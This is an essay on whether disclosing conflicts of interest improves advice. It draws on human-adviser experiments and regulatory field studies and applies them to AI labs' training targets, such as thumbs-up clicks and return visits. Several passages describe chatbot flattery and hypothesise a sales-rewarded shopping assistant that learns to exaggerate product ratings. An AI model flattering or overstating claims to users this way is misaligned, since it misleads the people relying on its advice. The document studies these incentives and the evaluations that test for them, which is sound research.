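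Most conflicted advisers recommended B. When they kept their conflict secret, 53 percent of the choosers who got this advice followed it. When they had to write that they would benefit if the chooser picked B, 81 percent did, even though the disclosure made choosers more suspicious. On a five-point scale, choosers' agreement that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86, while their discomfort about turning the advice down rose from 2.57 to 3.14.

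Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. "I gain if you pick B" can sound like "please pick B", and it is hard to refuse a request in person. A patient may also worry that rejecting a doctor's advice after the doctor discloses a conflict implies that the doctor is corrupt. Loewenstein and colleagues found signs of this worry when people played patients and listened to a recorded doctor. When the doctor disclosed a financial interest in the recommended treatment, participants trusted the doctor less but felt more uncomfortable saying no.

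The other five experiments varied the prizes, who made the disclosure, and whether the chooser could decide in private.

| Experiment | Condition | Choosers who followed the advice to pick B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 pairs) | Conflict secret | 53% |
| | Adviser disclosed it | 81% |
| 2 (62 pairs, larger prizes) | Conflict secret | 36% |
| | Adviser disclosed it | 82% |
| 3 (72 pairs) | Experimenter disclosed it | 52% |
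| | Adviser disclosed it | 84% |
| 4 (126 pairs) | Experimenter disclosed it, adviser unaware | 47% |
| | Experimenter disclosed it, adviser aware | 72% |
| | Adviser disclosed it | 92% |
| 5 (139 pairs) | Conflict secret, private choice | 15% |
| | Adviser disclosed it, private choice | 59% |
| | Conflict secret, choice in front of adviser | 28%, and still 28% after a private rethink |
| | Adviser disclosed it, choice in front of adviser | 88%, then 50% after a private rethink |
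| 6 (66 pairs, adviser knew of a mystery prize) | Conflict secret | 64% |
| | Adviser disclosed it | 87% |

In the fifth experiment, 43 percent of those who picked B in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict switched once the adviser had left. This is good evidence that choosers weren't simply being kind.

Disclosure did less harm when it came from someone other than the adviser, especially if the adviser didn't know about it. But even then about half of the choosers took the worse die, roughly the same share as in the first experiment when nothing was disclosed. The prizes differed a little, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the better arrangements mostly removed the harm of disclosure without adding much protection. Letting choosers decide in private helped only partly, since they were still far more likely to follow the advice after a disclosure than without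 one.

The first experiment also hinted at moral licensing. Advisers who had persuaded their chooser to take B could then roll either die themselves. Only 33 percent of those with a secret conflict took the better die, perhaps because taking it would have meant admitting that their advice was bad. Among those who had disclosed the conflict, 62 percent took it.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

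None of these advisers could refuse their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports one experiment in which advisers could not refuse the conflict and two in which they could.

In the first experiment, 97 advisers from the Pittsburgh area saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that exactly 409 were filled in. Each advised a partner who could see only nine of the dots. The partner earned $5 for guessing within 10 of the right number. The adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. The advice averaged 28.9 dots too high without disclosure and 91.5 too high with it. The partners said they trusted the disclosed advice less, but their guesses averaged about 100 dots too high, slightly worse than the advice.

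The second experiment had 101 pairs and 455 filled dots. This time advisers could either refuse the conflict and earn $5 if their partner was accurate, or accept it and earn $10 if their partner guessed at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63 percent accepted the conflict. When advisers knew their partner would see their choice, only 33 percent did. The average bias in the advice fell from 62.1 dots to 7.9, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 percent.

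The averages for advisers who refused and accepted the conflict show where the improvement came from.

| Average bias in advice, in dots | Refused the conflict | Accepted it | All advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | −0.7 (18 advisers) | 98.6 (31 advisers) | 62.1 |
| Disclosure | −13.8 (35 advisers) | 52.4 (17 advisers) | 7.9 |

Suppose disclosure had changed only how many advisers refused, and left the advice in each column as it was in the top row. The average bias would then have been:

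(35 × −0.72 + 17 × 98.61) / 52 ≈ 31.8

That is 30.4 dots below 62.1, out of a total fall of 54.3. Fewer conflicts therefore account for 56 percent of the improvement, and less exaggeration within the two columns accounts for the rest.

This calculation divides up the improvement but doesn't prove what caused it. Sah and Loewenstein assigned disclosure at random, so it probably did cause the overall improvement, but the advisers chose whether to accept the conflict. Those who refused only because of the disclosure may have been more scrupulous, and would have exaggerated by less than 98.6 dots if they had accepted. In that case, the calculation overstates how much their refusals helped. The result also depends on which row's advice figures are used. With those from the bottom row, fewer conflicts account for only 37 percent of the improvement. And the drop from 98.6 to 52.4 among advisers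 who accepted could easily be chance, since only 17 people accepted under disclosure and their advice varied enormously.

The result is clearer in the third experiment, where almost all of the improvement under mandatory disclosure came from fewer advisers accepting the conflict. The 248 advisers were alumni of an American university, and some could choose whether to disclose. Without disclosure, 39 percent accepted the conflict and the average bias was 56.7 dots. The figures were 23 percent and 31.9 dots with voluntary disclosure, and 16 percent and 22.9 dots with mandatory disclosure. The same calculation predicts a bias of 23.1 dots for mandatory disclosure. Advisers who accepted the conflict exaggerated by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose it.

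People who had chosen their conflict showed no sign of moral licensing. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it easier to feel honest about a conflict they couldn't avoid than about one they chose. Most of those who refused a conflict gave ethical reasons, although some also expected their partner to follow advice from someone without a conflict.

Voluntary disclosure did nearly as well as mandatory disclosure, and the difference in acceptance wasn't significant. But partners in this experiment got an explicit message whenever an adviser chose not to disclose, which people don't usually get. Sah and Loewenstein mention that films released without advance screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some moviegoers don't wonder why there are no reviews. A chatbot company that says nothing about return visits may benefit in the same way.

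### Experiments in which disclosure helped or did nothing

Disclosure has improved advice in other experiments, even when advisers couldn't refuse the conflict. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, name three examples. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe what each involved:

- Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build up a reputation.
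- Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired investors with financial advisers. Disclosure reduced bias when the investors could punish bad advice.
- Sah found that it reduced bias in medical settings, where advisers have a strong norm of putting patients first.

Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to recognize. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value lay within a narrow range, and many gave advice outside it. The client's feedback often exposed the lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice always paid a penalty if the investor asked for one. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, add that the penalties were very severe, like those in a malpractice claim. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew one option was clearly better,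 while the financial advisers had room for doubt, so the medical norm may not explain the difference.

Real conflicts are usually less clear-cut. A doctor who takes consulting fees from a drug company may sincerely believe its drug is best for the patient. Cain and Banker think disclosure does little about this kind of unintentional bias, because the patient can't tell biased advice from good advice and the doctor can't see the bias either.

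Their objection is persuasive for medicine, but disclosure can fail even when biased advice is plainly a lie. Advisers in the first dot experiment knew the exact answer, so any exaggeration was a lie, yet disclosure made them exaggerate more. Their partners couldn't catch them in time or punish them. Disclosure seems to depend on whether somebody can detect the bias and act on it. A chatbot may therefore be a better candidate for disclosure than a doctor. A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, tell it in half of the conversations that the user prefers the wrong answer, and count how often it gives that answer.

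Reputation might provide a milder kind of punishment. Deck and Tracy tested this with 72 people, half of them playing experts who estimated the value of two jars of coins for investors. An expert earned 75 cents each time an investor chose to consult them and another 50 cents if the investor then picked jar A. Investors rated the experts from one to five stars, and other investors saw the average. An extra star raised an expert's chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points.

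Without disclosure, the experts showed no detectable bias toward jar A. With disclosure, they valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. That's a small bias for jars worth about $18, and in some analyses it was only marginally significant. But the investors didn't correct for it. When they knew about the conflict, they were about 12 percentage points less likely to pick jar B for any given pair of estimates, and they didn't rate the experts significantly lower. Deck and Tracy caution that reputation may have limited bias so well without disclosure because the experts earned more from being consulted than from the conflict. A chatbot company that makes most of its money from advertisers might lose less from a damaged reputation.

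Field trials with patients have found smaller reactions. According to Deck and Tracy, a trial by Rose and colleagues (2019) found that disclosing doctors' financial ties made patients more aware of the ties but didn't affect whether patients came to their appointments or how much they trusted their doctor. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a trial by Pearson and colleagues (2006) to suggest that disclosure may increase trust, either because it seems honest or because patients see industry payments as a sign of professional standing. These findings are about patients' reactions, so they don't show whether the doctors gave different advice.

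### Would an AI company react the same way?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether disclosing a training target changes a chatbot's advice, so any answer is an inference from studies of human advisers. Some of the mechanisms in those studies apply to chatbots better than others.

People who are told about an adviser's conflict of interest may still discount the advice too little. This problem probably applies to AI advice too, because the listener does the discounting. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophancy warnings fit this pattern, since they lowered trust in the chatbot but hardly changed its influence, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's more specific card did better.

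The pressure to comply should be weaker with a chatbot. A user usually decides alone, and nobody loses a prize in front of them if they ignore the advice. A notice from the company is also more like the experimenter's note than the adviser's own disclosure. The pressure could return if the chatbot made the disclosure itself, particularly if the user was attached to it. Hearing "My company does better when you stay and talk" might make it harder to leave. A banner written by the company would avoid most of this risk.

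Moral licensing depends on having a conscience, and there is no good reason to think that a chatbot restrains itself out of guilt until it has warned the user. But disclosure could ease the consciences of the people who build it. If ChatGPT had carried a notice in April 2025 that ratings shaped its answers, a colleague could have told the staff who were uneasy about its flattery that users already knew. Companies may also have less restraint to lose than individuals. Cain reviews experiments in which groups behaved more selfishly than individuals, for instance by offering the other side less when splitting a sum of money.

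Strategic exaggeration is the most interesting case, because a model might learn it without expecting anything. Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant with a reward for each sale, plus a small penalty for exaggeration. A user buys a laptop only after coming to believe that it deserves at least some score T out of 10. If users discount the assistant's praise by a fraction d, the lowest rating that still makes the sale is:

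rating = T / (1 − d)

If T is 6 and users don't discount the assistant's ratings, the assistant needs to rate the laptop 6. If a disclosure leads users to discount the ratings by 25 percent, the rating needs to be 8, and at 40 percent it needs to be 10. Nobody has to plan this, because after the disclosure only the stronger claims earn the reward.

Users who discount the score by the expected amount end up believing what they would have believed without the disclosure. Those who missed the notice are worse off, because they now believe the exaggerated claim that a laptop deserves an 8. If users discount by more than 40 percent, even a perfect score won't persuade them to buy, so exaggerating no longer works.

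A different reward can reverse the result. If the company rewards every small gain in persuasion, and the penalty grows with the square of the claim's strength s, the model maximizes:

(1 − d)s − cs²/2

Here c sets the size of the penalty. The best strength is (1 − d)/c, which falls as users discount more, because each exaggeration gains less belief for the same penalty. The advisers who toned down their advice behaved similarly. Disclosure could also increase or decrease flattery. Skeptical users might need more praise before they click thumbs-up, or they might start giving gushing answers a thumbs-down.

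Either effect can occur only if the company keeps training the model on feedback from people who have seen the disclosure. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that sold e-books was the same with and without the "Sponsored" labels, so it could not learn stronger sales talk in response to them. A model retrained on live feedback could do so with every update.

### Which conflicts can a lab avoid?

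Advice from human advisers improved most when they could remove their conflict of interest and disclose that they had done so. A conflict is avoidable for an AI company if the company could remove it and still sell much the same product.

Several of the conflicts behind flattery pass this test. A lab can stop rewarding thumbs-up clicks, as OpenAI effectively did when it withdrew the April 2025 update, or give them less weight. It can count return visits for its business records without using them to decide which version to release. It can run ads and still train its model to ignore who the advertisers are.

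Other conflicts are built into how a company makes money. A company that sells subscriptions needs people to keep paying, and one that sells advertising earns more when people use the product more. A flat monthly fee creates a different conflict, because each answer costs the company money to compute, and shorter or less careful answers cost less. A company that discloses these conflicts is in about the same position as the advisers in the first dot experiment. It has been honest about conflicts it can't do much about, and it may feel freer to exploit them.

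Some conflicts become harder to avoid over time. When OpenAI was preparing to test advertising in January 2026, it could still have decided not to. Once a company depends on advertising revenue to pay for its computing, it can't easily give up that revenue. Disclosure is therefore more likely to affect the decision if it comes before the company adopts a new source of revenue.

Even an avoidable conflict can be expensive to give up. Advisers in the second dot experiment who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. That difference is small, so the experiment is a poor guide to what a company would do with millions of users at stake. Platformer reported that engagement fell when OpenAI made its model less sycophantic.

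Advisers can also gain trust by refusing a conflict. Under mandatory disclosure in the third dot experiment, partners rated their trust at 3.91 out of 5 when the adviser had refused the conflict and 2.86 when the adviser had accepted it. Advisers who refused didn't earn significantly less. But the partners could rely on the experimenters to make sure the disclosure was true, and chatbot users have no such guarantee. Clients also don't always penalize conflicts. In a later version of Deck and Tracy's experiment, experts who could choose whether to have a conflict overwhelmingly chose to have one, and investors neither avoided them nor discounted their advice any more than other advice.

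A disclosure rule is therefore more likely to improve advice if it requires a company to disclose its decisions rather than its circumstances. A company asked whether return visits affected which version it shipped can give a different answer at the next release, but if it is asked whether it earns more when people use its product more, its answer will be the same every year.

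## Predicting what labs will do

Organizations often change what they do once they have to report it, even when few customers read the report. The size of the change varies widely. In the field studies below, one American disclosure rule cut the payments it covered by 2 percent, and another cut violations of drinking water standards by about a third. The likely reasons for that difference are the best guide to how an AI lab would respond.

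### Reports from a monopoly

Since 1999, American water utilities have had to tell their customers every year about any violations of federal standards, though customers can do very little about them. Almost every utility is a monopoly in its area, and households drink so little of the water they buy that switching to bottled water would barely affect the utility's income.

*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, comparing large utilities, which had to mail their water quality report to every customer, with smaller ones that didn't. The mailing requirement cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. But violations were already rare. *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, also by Bennear and Olmstead, reports that a large utility in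 the state had averaged about one every two years.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the test with 46,900 systems across the country. Systems with more than 500 customers had to publish the report, while smaller ones only had to supply it on request. The researchers matched each larger system with a smaller one that had the same kind of owner and water source, was in the same region and had a similar record. After the rule took effect, health violations per system per year fell by 0.023 in the larger group and rose by about 0.016 in the smaller one:

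effect = −0.023 − 0.016 = −0.039

The larger systems averaged 0.119 violations a year, so this is a reduction of about 33 percent. Two fifths of it comes from the smaller systems getting worse, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the larger ones would have gotten worse too without the rule. Baker and colleagues tested this assumption by pretending the rule had started in each year from 1994 to 1997, and found no effect in any of them. A bigger worry is that the effect disappears in one version of the analysis that leaves out utilities with more than 10,000 customers, so large utilities may account for much of it.

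Mailing the report had no consistent effect beyond that of publishing it. If utilities had been responding mainly to the number of readers, mailing should have mattered more.

After the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead suspected that disclosure affected the utilities, which are monopolies, through political pressure. Customers can complain to local officials, and the utilities learned nothing new from the reports because they were already reporting their violations to the state. By 2023 the researchers leaned toward a different explanation, that utilities had got better at preventing violations. The effect was about the same in rich and poor areas and in Democratic and Republican ones, and it lasted for all four years of the data. They had no records of what utilities did internally, so this remains a guess.

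The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If public reporting works by making managers pay attention to a number, reporting return visits will change little, because managers at a chatbot company already watch them closely. Reporting a measure of flattery that only a few researchers look at might change more. If public reporting works through fear of angry customers, its effect depends largely on whether customers would get angry about a reward signal.

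A water utility that reports a violation admits breaking a legal limit. No law limits how much a chatbot may flatter, so a lab that reports rewarding thumbs-up clicks admits to nothing illegal. Bennear and Olmstead say that disclosure added to the existing water rules and didn't replace them.

### Did pollution fall, or only the reports of it?

The toxic pollution reports that American chief executives had to sign went into a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created the inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 2007, reported releases had fallen by more than 40 percent, and many people regarded the inventory as one of the most successful pollution policies ever, according to *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment* (Bui and Helgeson, 2007).

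Bui and Helgeson point out that nobody tracked these releases before reporting began, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with. They followed makers of printed circuit boards from 1988 to 2003, during which the industry's reported releases fell by more than 96 percent, partly because the dirtiest plants closed. The surviving industry did become cleaner, with pollution per board falling from 0.03 to 0.004 pounds, but ordinary regulation was also reducing pollution. Bui and Helgeson estimate that releases would have been 125 to 245 percent higher without the stricter air rules that apply in heavily polluted counties.

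Bui and Helgeson's most useful comparison for AI is between states. Releases fell further in states that had announced a target for reducing them, though most of those states had no penalty for missing it. They infer that companies expected binding rules if they ignored the informal ones. AI labs face a similar prospect, so a lab that changes its optimization target soon after a disclosure law passes may be trying to avoid another law.

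The reported reductions also may not all have been real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always show up in the readings. It also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of naturally occurring data, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with a 9. Reports for lead and nitric acid didn't follow this pattern, which suggests that plants weren't estimating those emissions accurately.

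Companies also overstate their pollution by mistake. ProPublica found that a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Boeing had counted the chromium it bought without subtracting what ended up on its planes or in its filters. The figures made it look as if the company was poisoning its neighbors, yet they stood for four years without any public outcry. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about them, Boeing replied that they were accurate. Boeing would surely have checked the figures if it had feared the consequences of disclosing them.

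### A profitable practice

A water utility gains little by violating a standard. But drug companies pay doctors because it helps sell drugs, and those payments are legal. The United States made them public nationwide in 2014, after several states had introduced their own disclosure rules.

Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda studied payments from 16 brands of diabetes drug to about 50,000 doctors over 29 months. They used the states' different starting dates for disclosure to separate its effect from other trends. Monthly payments fell by an average of 2 percent, but they increased significantly for 14 percent of drug-doctor pairs. The decline was smaller for the doctors who had received and prescribed the most, who were presumably the most valuable to the drug companies.

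Using return visits to choose between versions of a chatbot is much more like paying doctors than like letting bacteria into the water, because it is legal, it brings in money, and the companies that gain the most from it have the most reason to continue. Thumbs-up clicks are a less clear case because a lab can get feedback in other ways.

### Warning labels in Chile

In June 2016 Chile began requiring warning labels on the front of packaged food that exceeded set limits. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) compared the contents of 94 breakfast cereals before and after the change. Sugar concentration fell by 11.5 percent and calories by 2.8 percent. The study had no comparison group of similar cereals not subject to the rule, but many recipes ended up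 just below the limits, which is hard to explain without the rule.

Shoppers had responded too. Using purchases by 524,000 regular Walmart customers, Barahona and colleagues found that demand for labeled cereals that people had wrongly thought were low in sugar and calories fell by 40 percent relative to unlabeled cereals. Demand for cereals that everybody knew were sugary fell only slightly and temporarily. A label might have similarly little effect on the use of a chatbot that people already regard as a flatterer.

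The researchers then built a model of the market to estimate the benefits. If manufacturers hadn't changed their recipes or prices, the labels would have been worth about 1.1 percent of cereal spending to consumers. With those changes, the labels were worth 1.8 percent, and even shoppers who ignored them got healthier cereal. But manufacturers may not have been responding only to shoppers. The same law banned schools from selling labeled products and companies from advertising them to children under 14, so getting below the limit let manufacturers keep selling in schools and advertising to those children.

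How much manufacturers reformulated depended heavily on the product. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) found that companies reformulated nearly every yogurt that had been over the limit, but only 5 percent of the cookies. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but sugar also gives a cookie bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. When the limits later tightened, manufacturers moved below the new ones only where this was cheap.

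A chatbot company may find it easier to optimize less for thumbs-up ratings than for return visits, just as sugar is easier to cut from yogurt than from cookies. OpenAI lost engagement when it reduced flattery, which suggests that return visits would be harder to give up.

Chile's limits also gave manufacturers a threshold to get below. A statement of a chatbot's training goals has no such threshold, but a yes-or-no question about whether the chatbot is trained to increase return visits can work like one, because a company can change its answer to "no" by stopping that training. The answers also need to differ between companies, since a "yes" on every chatbot would give users little help in choosing one. In Chile, categories that made up 59 percent of spending had labels on nearly all of their products or on almost none, so the labels gave shoppers little help in choosing.

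Barahona and colleagues found that the limit that best informs shoppers is higher than the best limit when manufacturers can change their recipes. In their model, choosing the lower limit reduced sugar intake by a further 38 percent. A drafter who wants labs to improve may likewise need to ask them a different question from the one that best informs users.

### Complying without improving

In January 2023, the United States began requiring food labels to declare sesame as a major allergen. Keeping stray seeds out of a product was difficult and expensive for many bakers, so some added a little sesame to bread that hadn't contained any and listed it on the label. The labels were accurate, but people with sesame allergies had fewer foods they could eat. Shen and colleagues, citing Associated Press reporting, note that companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than for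 declaring too little.

A lab could keep readers from knowing which metrics matter by declaring every one it has ever looked at, including accuracy, approval, return visits, revenue and forty others. Regulators could not then accuse it of leaving anything out. The lab might also feel freer to use those metrics once it had declared them, as advisers did in Sah and Loewenstein's first dot experiment.

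A lab could also comply by improving only what the report covers. Baker and colleagues looked for this in the water data. Utilities kill microbes with chemicals that can leave byproducts suspected of causing cancer, so they could have reduced microbial violations, which alarm customers, by causing more byproduct violations, which don't. The researchers found no sign of this, although byproduct violations were so rare that they could have missed it. They also couldn't check whether utilities had chosen water samples to avoid detecting violations, a practice found in earlier research.

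A chatbot company could easily switch measures. If it had to disclose that it chose versions by return visits, it could choose them by weekly conversations per user instead, which would probably favor mostly the same versions. If it had to disclose a reward for thumbs-up clicks, it could instead train on users' choices between pairs of answers.

Vague disclosures would take labs even less effort. Shen and colleagues expect some developers to describe their training data with phrases like "publicly available online content". Optimization targets are even easier to describe vaguely, because a company can state a hope instead of a measurement. A drafter can test a proposed disclosure by asking what internal record would prove it untrue. The minutes of one launch meeting might be enough to disprove "we do not use return visits to choose between versions", but no record could disprove "we want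 our model to be helpful".

### Why silence doesn't give companies away

According to a well-known argument, disclosure should not require a law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that customers can force companies to disclose by assuming the worst of those that stay silent.

Suppose five labs know that their chatbots flatter users in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of conversations. If nobody publishes, a user who knows this range will assume 30 percent for each. The labs at 10 and 20 look better if they publish, so they do. The silent labs now average 40 percent, which gives the lab at 30 a reason to publish. The remaining two average 45, so the lab at 40 publishes as well. Only the lab at 50 is still silent, and users can infer its rate from its silence. Economists call this unraveling.

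Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in a laboratory experiment. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for accuracy, and the first earned more when the guess was high. Players usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. The guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, so hiding low numbers increased the first player's earnings. Guessers became more skeptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

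Chatbot users get no such feedback. If they kept assuming 30 percent for any lab that published nothing, labs with figures of 40 and 50 percent would never publish. Voluntary disclosure would therefore cover the labs with the lowest figures, and a mandate would mainly add information about those with the highest.

Unraveling also requires conditions that the chatbot market currently lacks. A lab must have measured how much its chatbot flatters users, and users must know that it did. OpenAI had no such measurement to withhold in April 2025. Users must also be able to trust the figures that labs publish, since otherwise the lab that scores 50 can announce 10. Finally, users must agree on which end of the scale is better, and in the experiments many people preferred the chatbot that flattered them.

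### What AI companies have done under scrutiny

The longest record of voluntary disclosure by AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies up to 100 points for publishing particular facts about a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between two and six points.

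The fall partly reflects changes in the index. For 2025 the researchers replaced many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Scores had risen in 2024 because the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions. But some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, then stopped, even though its overall score was among the highest.

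Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The top three, IBM (95 points), Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which fits the idea that business customers make better use of disclosures than consumers do. Only one of the 100 questions is specifically about whether a company clearly describes what each stage of training was meant to achieve, so a company that prefers not to disclose its targets would lose only one point.

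The index ranks companies by how much they disclose, whereas Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, ranked them by how well their products worked. The audit tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's gender from photographs. IBM's and Face++'s software misclassified roughly 35 percent of darker-skinned women and Microsoft's about 21 percent, while all three products misclassified fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

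Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies. At Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't included, the rates were 31.4 and 22.5 percent. Being named seems to have made the difference, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. The three named companies also knew what kind of test to prepare for. Still, a large error rate next to a competitor's smaller one gave the companies a specific problem to fix, and fixing it made the product better.

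Meta acted even faster, removing its chatbot rules on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them in August 2025. Burtell and Mahmood describe several other quick reactions. Google replaced its Gemini image model within three weeks of the outcry over its historical pictures, and withdrew another model after it invented criminal allegations against Senator Marsha Blackburn. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for people under 18 in October 2025, after a series of child safety incidents in the industry.

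These cases probably make exposure look more powerful than it is, because people remember the scandals that led to a change and nobody keeps a list of the ones that companies ignored. Deleting a paragraph from a rulebook is also easy and doesn't show how the chatbots behaved afterward.

A forecast based on Meta's reaction to Reuters would be too optimistic about the effect of an annual filing. A journalist picks the most damaging passage out of 200 pages and asks one company about it. A company with a standing duty to report writes the document itself, knows when it will come out, and may find that nobody reads it.

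But a standing duty can also prevent problems before they become scandals. If Meta's staff had known that parents would be able to read the rules, somebody might have objected to the passage before it went in, and no news story would have recorded that success. The water studies could detect such effects because utilities had been reporting violations to regulators for years before they had to tell customers. A duty also applies to companies that no journalist has looked into yet, as Amazon and Kairos show, and it continues to apply after public attention has moved on.

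### When a lab would change its target

The cases suggest that an organization is most likely to change when outsiders can easily compare it with a limit or a competitor, when it has a cheap alternative, when looking bad would lose it money or get it into legal trouble, and when someone it fears is paying attention. The entries below are rough judgments, except for the measured responses.

| Case | Comparison | Cheap alternative? | Cost of looking bad | Audience to fear | Response |
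|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water violations | Legal limit | Often | Evidence of a legal breach | Customers and officials | About 33% fewer |
| Payments to doctors | Searchable database | No | Low | Few people | 2% lower |
| Chilean yogurt | Warning label | Yes | Lost sales; school and advertising bans | Shoppers | Nearly all reformulated |
| Chilean cookies | Warning label | No | Same as yogurt | Shoppers | 5% reformulated |
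| Gender Shades companies | Competitors' error rates | Yes | Reputation | Press and business customers | Errors down 17.7 to 30.4 points |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Ordinary standards of decency | Yes | Severe | Parents and legislators | Passages removed |

A lab with an embarrassing target can do one of three things. It can disclose the target plainly and keep it, change it, or keep it and describe it vaguely. Suppose that G is the profit it would give up by changing, L is what it would lose if an audience it fears understood the target, p is the chance of that after a plain disclosure, q is the chance after a vague one, and v is the cost of the vague wording, including lawyers. The expected costs are:

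- plain disclosure, same target: p × L
- new target: G
- vague disclosure, same target: v + q × L

The lab changes its target only if G is the smallest of the three. In an invented example, G is $40 million, L is $200 million and v is $1 million. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.05, a plain disclosure costs $20 million and a vague one $11 million, so the lab chooses the vague one. If a notice in the chat window raises p to 0.3, a plain disclosure costs $60 million, but the vague one still costs $11 million. The lab would change its target only if q also rose above 0.195, meaning that somebody saw through the vague wording about one time in five. Requiring a prominent notice is therefore of little use unless the rule also makes vague wording risky.

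G depends partly on what other labs do. A lab may lose users to a more flattering competitor if it alone stops selecting for return visits, but it would lose less if every lab stopped. An industry-wide duty could therefore lower G in a way that a scandal at one company can't. For that to happen, each lab would have to expect the others to change, and it can judge that better if it has read their filings.

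Based on these figures and precedents, a disclosure rule would probably get labs to give less weight to one-click ratings, which they can replace fairly easily. With return visits, most labs would sooner reword the disclosure or switch to a similar metric that the rule doesn't name than give them less weight, unless a regulator or a large customer could notice.

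## Checking that a disclosure is true

Suppose a chatbot company publishes three statements: its model doesn't flatter users, thumbs-up clicks had no weight in training, and return visits played no part in choosing which version to ship. Anyone with an account can test the model for flattery. An auditor needs the company's reward code and training logs to check the statement about clicks. The statement about return visits concerns a decision that people made, so the evidence is in their records and memories.

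In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Chan similarly distinguishes behavioral evidence, which comes from observing a model, from process evidence, which comes from knowing what its developer did. Neither can replace the other. Because a reward doesn't determine what a model learns, a company could truthfully report that it didn't reward clicks in training and still release a model that flatters users.

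### Turning a specification into a test

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested 16 models from six developers against rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. One of OpenAI's rules tells the model to be "rationally optimistic", and it went through these steps:

1. The researchers split each document into separate statements. OpenAI's produced 46.
2. A language model invented situations in which the statement would matter, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement.
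3. The same model wrote messages for each situation, tried them out, and used the scores to write better ones. The researchers kept 20 per statement, aiming for a mix that would draw out both good and bad answers, and checked a small sample by hand.
4. The model under test answered each message.
5. A judge, which was also a language model, read the statement, some examples and the answer, and marked the answer as compliant or not. GPT-4.1 failed on optimism because it made unrealistic guarantees.

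When each company's model judged its own compliance with the company's rules, Anthropic's complied 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. Ahmed and colleagues used self-judging to set a minimum standard, that a model should at least follow its maker's rules when its maker's own model is the judge. Scores were fairly similar when models from all three companies judged together. Google's score may be unfair, because its rules came from an older research chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether they still apply. The percentages don't measure compliance in everyday use, because the researchers looked for messages that would cause trouble.

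OpenAI now runs a test like this on its own models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each conversation has a note explaining what compliance means in that case. In one, a developer has told the chatbot to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three, so the right answer is one haiku. A grading model scores every answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72 percent of the time, and later models passed between 80 and 89 percent of the time.

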